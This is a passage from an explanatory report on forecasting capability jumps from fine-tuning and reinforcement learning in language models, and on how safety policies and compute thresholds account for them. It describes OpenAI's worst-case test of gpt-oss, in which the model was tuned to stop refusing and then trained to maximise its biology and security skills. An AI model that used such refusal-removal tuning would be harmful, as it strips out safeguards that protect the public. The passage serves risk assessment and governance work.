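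This is probably the most useful result for modest systems, because measuring pre-training loss takes little compute. It has two drawbacks. Losses are comparable only if both models are tested on the same text. And Shen and colleagues used a straight line because most of their runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, as most low-compute tuning runs will be. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, another 2026 paper, suggests pass@k as a second low-compute guide, since base models that scored higher on it generally still did after reinforcement learning.

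Prediction looks less promising outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests forecasts at 10 to 100 times the computation used to make them and concludes that no scaling law holds for every task.

### Which problems will a model learn to solve?

A forecast of the average score doesn't identify which problems will become solvable. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, studied this with 18 tuned versions of two base models, each with 1.5 billion weights. Most of the tuned versions came from other research groups, which had used different data and methods. Duan looked at competition problems that the base model solved occasionally, but in no more than about 10% of attempts.

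When different groups tuned the same base model, their versions tended to improve on the same problems, so in principle most of the pattern was predictable. Duan tried to predict it from information available before tuning, including the base model's success rate, the probability it gave to a correct solution, and a larger model's success rate. The best signal or combination of signals explained only 30% of the predictable variation for one base model and 24% for the other.

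The gains of a single existing tuned version predicted those of a new version better than all the earlier signals combined. The correlations were 0.52 and 0.33 for the first base model, and 0.34 and 0.17 for the second. But the two base models improved on largely different problems, with a correlation of only 0.25, so this method doesn't help with a model that nobody has tuned. Duan also left out problems that the base model never solved, where the most surprising gains would appear.

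*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combines versions of a model trained on different rewards to predict how the model would behave after training on a new one. Suppose training for accuracy makes an answer twice as likely, and training for brevity makes it three times as likely. Training on the sum of the two rewards should make it about six times as likely, before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to one. This is exact only in theory and only for rewards that are weighted sums of the old ones, but Hamidieh and colleagues found that it often works approximately for others. The effects of a reward unlike anything people have trained on before would presumably be much harder to predict.

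### Testing a model by tuning it

Pass@k and excess description length can suggest that a model has a latent capability. A more direct test is to train the model for the skill and measure the result. This test matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and tune them and the developer can't take them back.

OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The larger model, with about 120 billion weights, was among the strongest open models of its day, so it illustrates the method rather than a modest system. The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning to make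 it as capable as possible in biology and computer security.

The tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3 overall on the company's own tests, and about level with o3 on average on a set of outside biology tests. Its biology scores rose substantially during training, partly because it stopped refusing to answer, but its security scores barely changed. Most of the remaining security failures came from general problems, such as poor use of time, which the original training had already tried to fix. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the tuned model had not reached the level OpenAI calls High in either field. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b.

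The comparison with other open models is less certain. Wallace and colleagues did not tune those models in the same way, so they probably underestimated their capabilities.

### Why the result is a floor

Tuning can show that a skill is within reach, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the skill is out of reach. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their own attempt may have fallen short. Their training data were fairly small and left out some skills, their tools were simple, and they did not try further pre-training on material that OpenAI had filtered out. Methods also improve after a test, as o1 showed six months after METR's experiment with GPT-4.

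The chance of finding a jump also depends on how many people try. Suppose one attempt in a thousand would find a method that works, and that attempts are independent. A team that makes 20 attempts before release would have a 98% chance of finding nothing. If 5,000 people then download the model and each makes one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. These numbers are invented, and most of the 5,000 would be less skilled than OpenAI's researchers, but a careful test can easily miss a method that the public later finds.

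Such tests are also rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model its authors knew of whose developer had reported one before release. It adds that testing every possible modification would take far too much computation, while making a single modification may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Developers have even less reason to run an expensive test on a small model that seems harmless.

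### The next target

No existing method predicts which task or tuning method will produce the next jump. The methods above all work only after someone has chosen a skill or task to study, or begun training. Snell and colleagues' method needs a task with examples, Khatri and colleagues' needs the first part of a training run, and Duan's best predictor is another team's finished model. Testing for a skill by tuning requires someone to name it first.

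Prediction therefore tends to become possible just after the first success. Once one team has shown that a method works on a task, others can estimate how much further it will improve performance and try it on similar tasks.

Forecasters could reach that first success sooner by looking for it. The thousand-example training in *s1* took about seven processor-hours, which would cost roughly $14 at $2 an hour. At that price, computation for a short trial on each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $14,000. The examples and scoring would cost far more, and a short trial could miss gains that need long training. The survey would also miss any task that nobody had thought to list.

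### Leaving a margin

Rules can leave room for a gain even if nobody can predict it. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which a developer takes protective measures before its model reaches a dangerous level. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of tasks. With a buffer, the developer might restrict the model at 20%, in case later tuning raises its score to 50%. They cite Anthropic's 2023 safety policy as an example. The policy counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, and the warning level as reached if the model passed half of the tasks.

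Companies have also tried to account for later tuning in their testing schedules. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computation and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computation, or after six months' worth of tuning and similar improvements. The company used calendar time because it had no better measure of how much those improvements added. Both companies have since revised their documents.

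The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a broader version of the same idea. Companies that sign it and develop the most capable models agree to set safety margins that allow for improvements after testing and for tests that didn't show a model's full ability. The code lets each company choose the size of its margins.

Choosing the size of the margin is difficult. Most of the changes that Davidson and colleagues studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase, so a sixfold margin would be too small for many of them. A margin large enough for the rarest gains would restrict many models that never become dangerous. A company that runs the model on its own computers can use a smaller margin because it can monitor the model's use and cut off access. For open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight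 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging a release by what a well-funded user could make the model do through tuning. An open model would then count as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a closed one.

### When does tuning make someone a developer?

Lawmakers must also decide when a person who tunes someone else's model should take on a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as a provider if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training.

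The table compares this line with earlier cases, treating them as if an outside company had done the tuning. The figures are rough. The one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes from Khatri and colleagues and is based on processor-hours.

| Case | Tuning as a share of the original training | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | About 33% | Borderline |
| Minerva, smallest version | About 20% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | No |
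| Toolformer | 0.1% | No |

Codex is at the threshold only because OpenAI trained it on an unusually large amount of code. The tuning that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero would have needed about nine times as much computation to reach the threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead uses a fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the limit by leaving them out of the count. But the law's duties fall on developers who have used, or intend to use, that much computation themselves. They would not apply to someone who downloads a frontier model and tunes it with little additional computation.

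### Can a computation threshold catch a cheap change?

Llama-3.1-8B shows how far such a change is from either limit. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its pre-training took about

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7.5 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. That is less than a hundredth of the California threshold, so ordinary tuning could never bring the model near it. The EU line would be a third of the total, or 2.5 × 10²³ operations. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at top speed, and reaches a tenth of that in practice, would need about 700,000 hours. At $2 an hour, the bill would be roughly $1.4 million. Tuning VibeThinker-1.5B, which outscored the original R1 on AIME, cost $7,800.

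So neither threshold can catch a change that takes little computation to make to a modest model. This is true almost by definition, because the change adds little computation and the model usually took little to begin with. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues made the same objection to rules based on large training runs, and argued that regulators would also need ways to govern tuning and the use of finished systems.

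If regulators lowered the threshold enough to include a seven-hour run, the rule would cover an enormous number of students, hobbyists and small companies. If one tuning run in 200 produced a jump, 199 of every 200 developers it covered would have produced none, and most of the jumps that did occur would be harmless. A limit on computation also can't distinguish a model tuned to write poetry from one tuned to find security flaws.

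The alternative is to regulate what a model can do. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than computation, including its capabilities. This could in principle apply to a small tuned model, but only after someone has tested it for the right skill. The developer of an open model can act on such a test only before releasing it.
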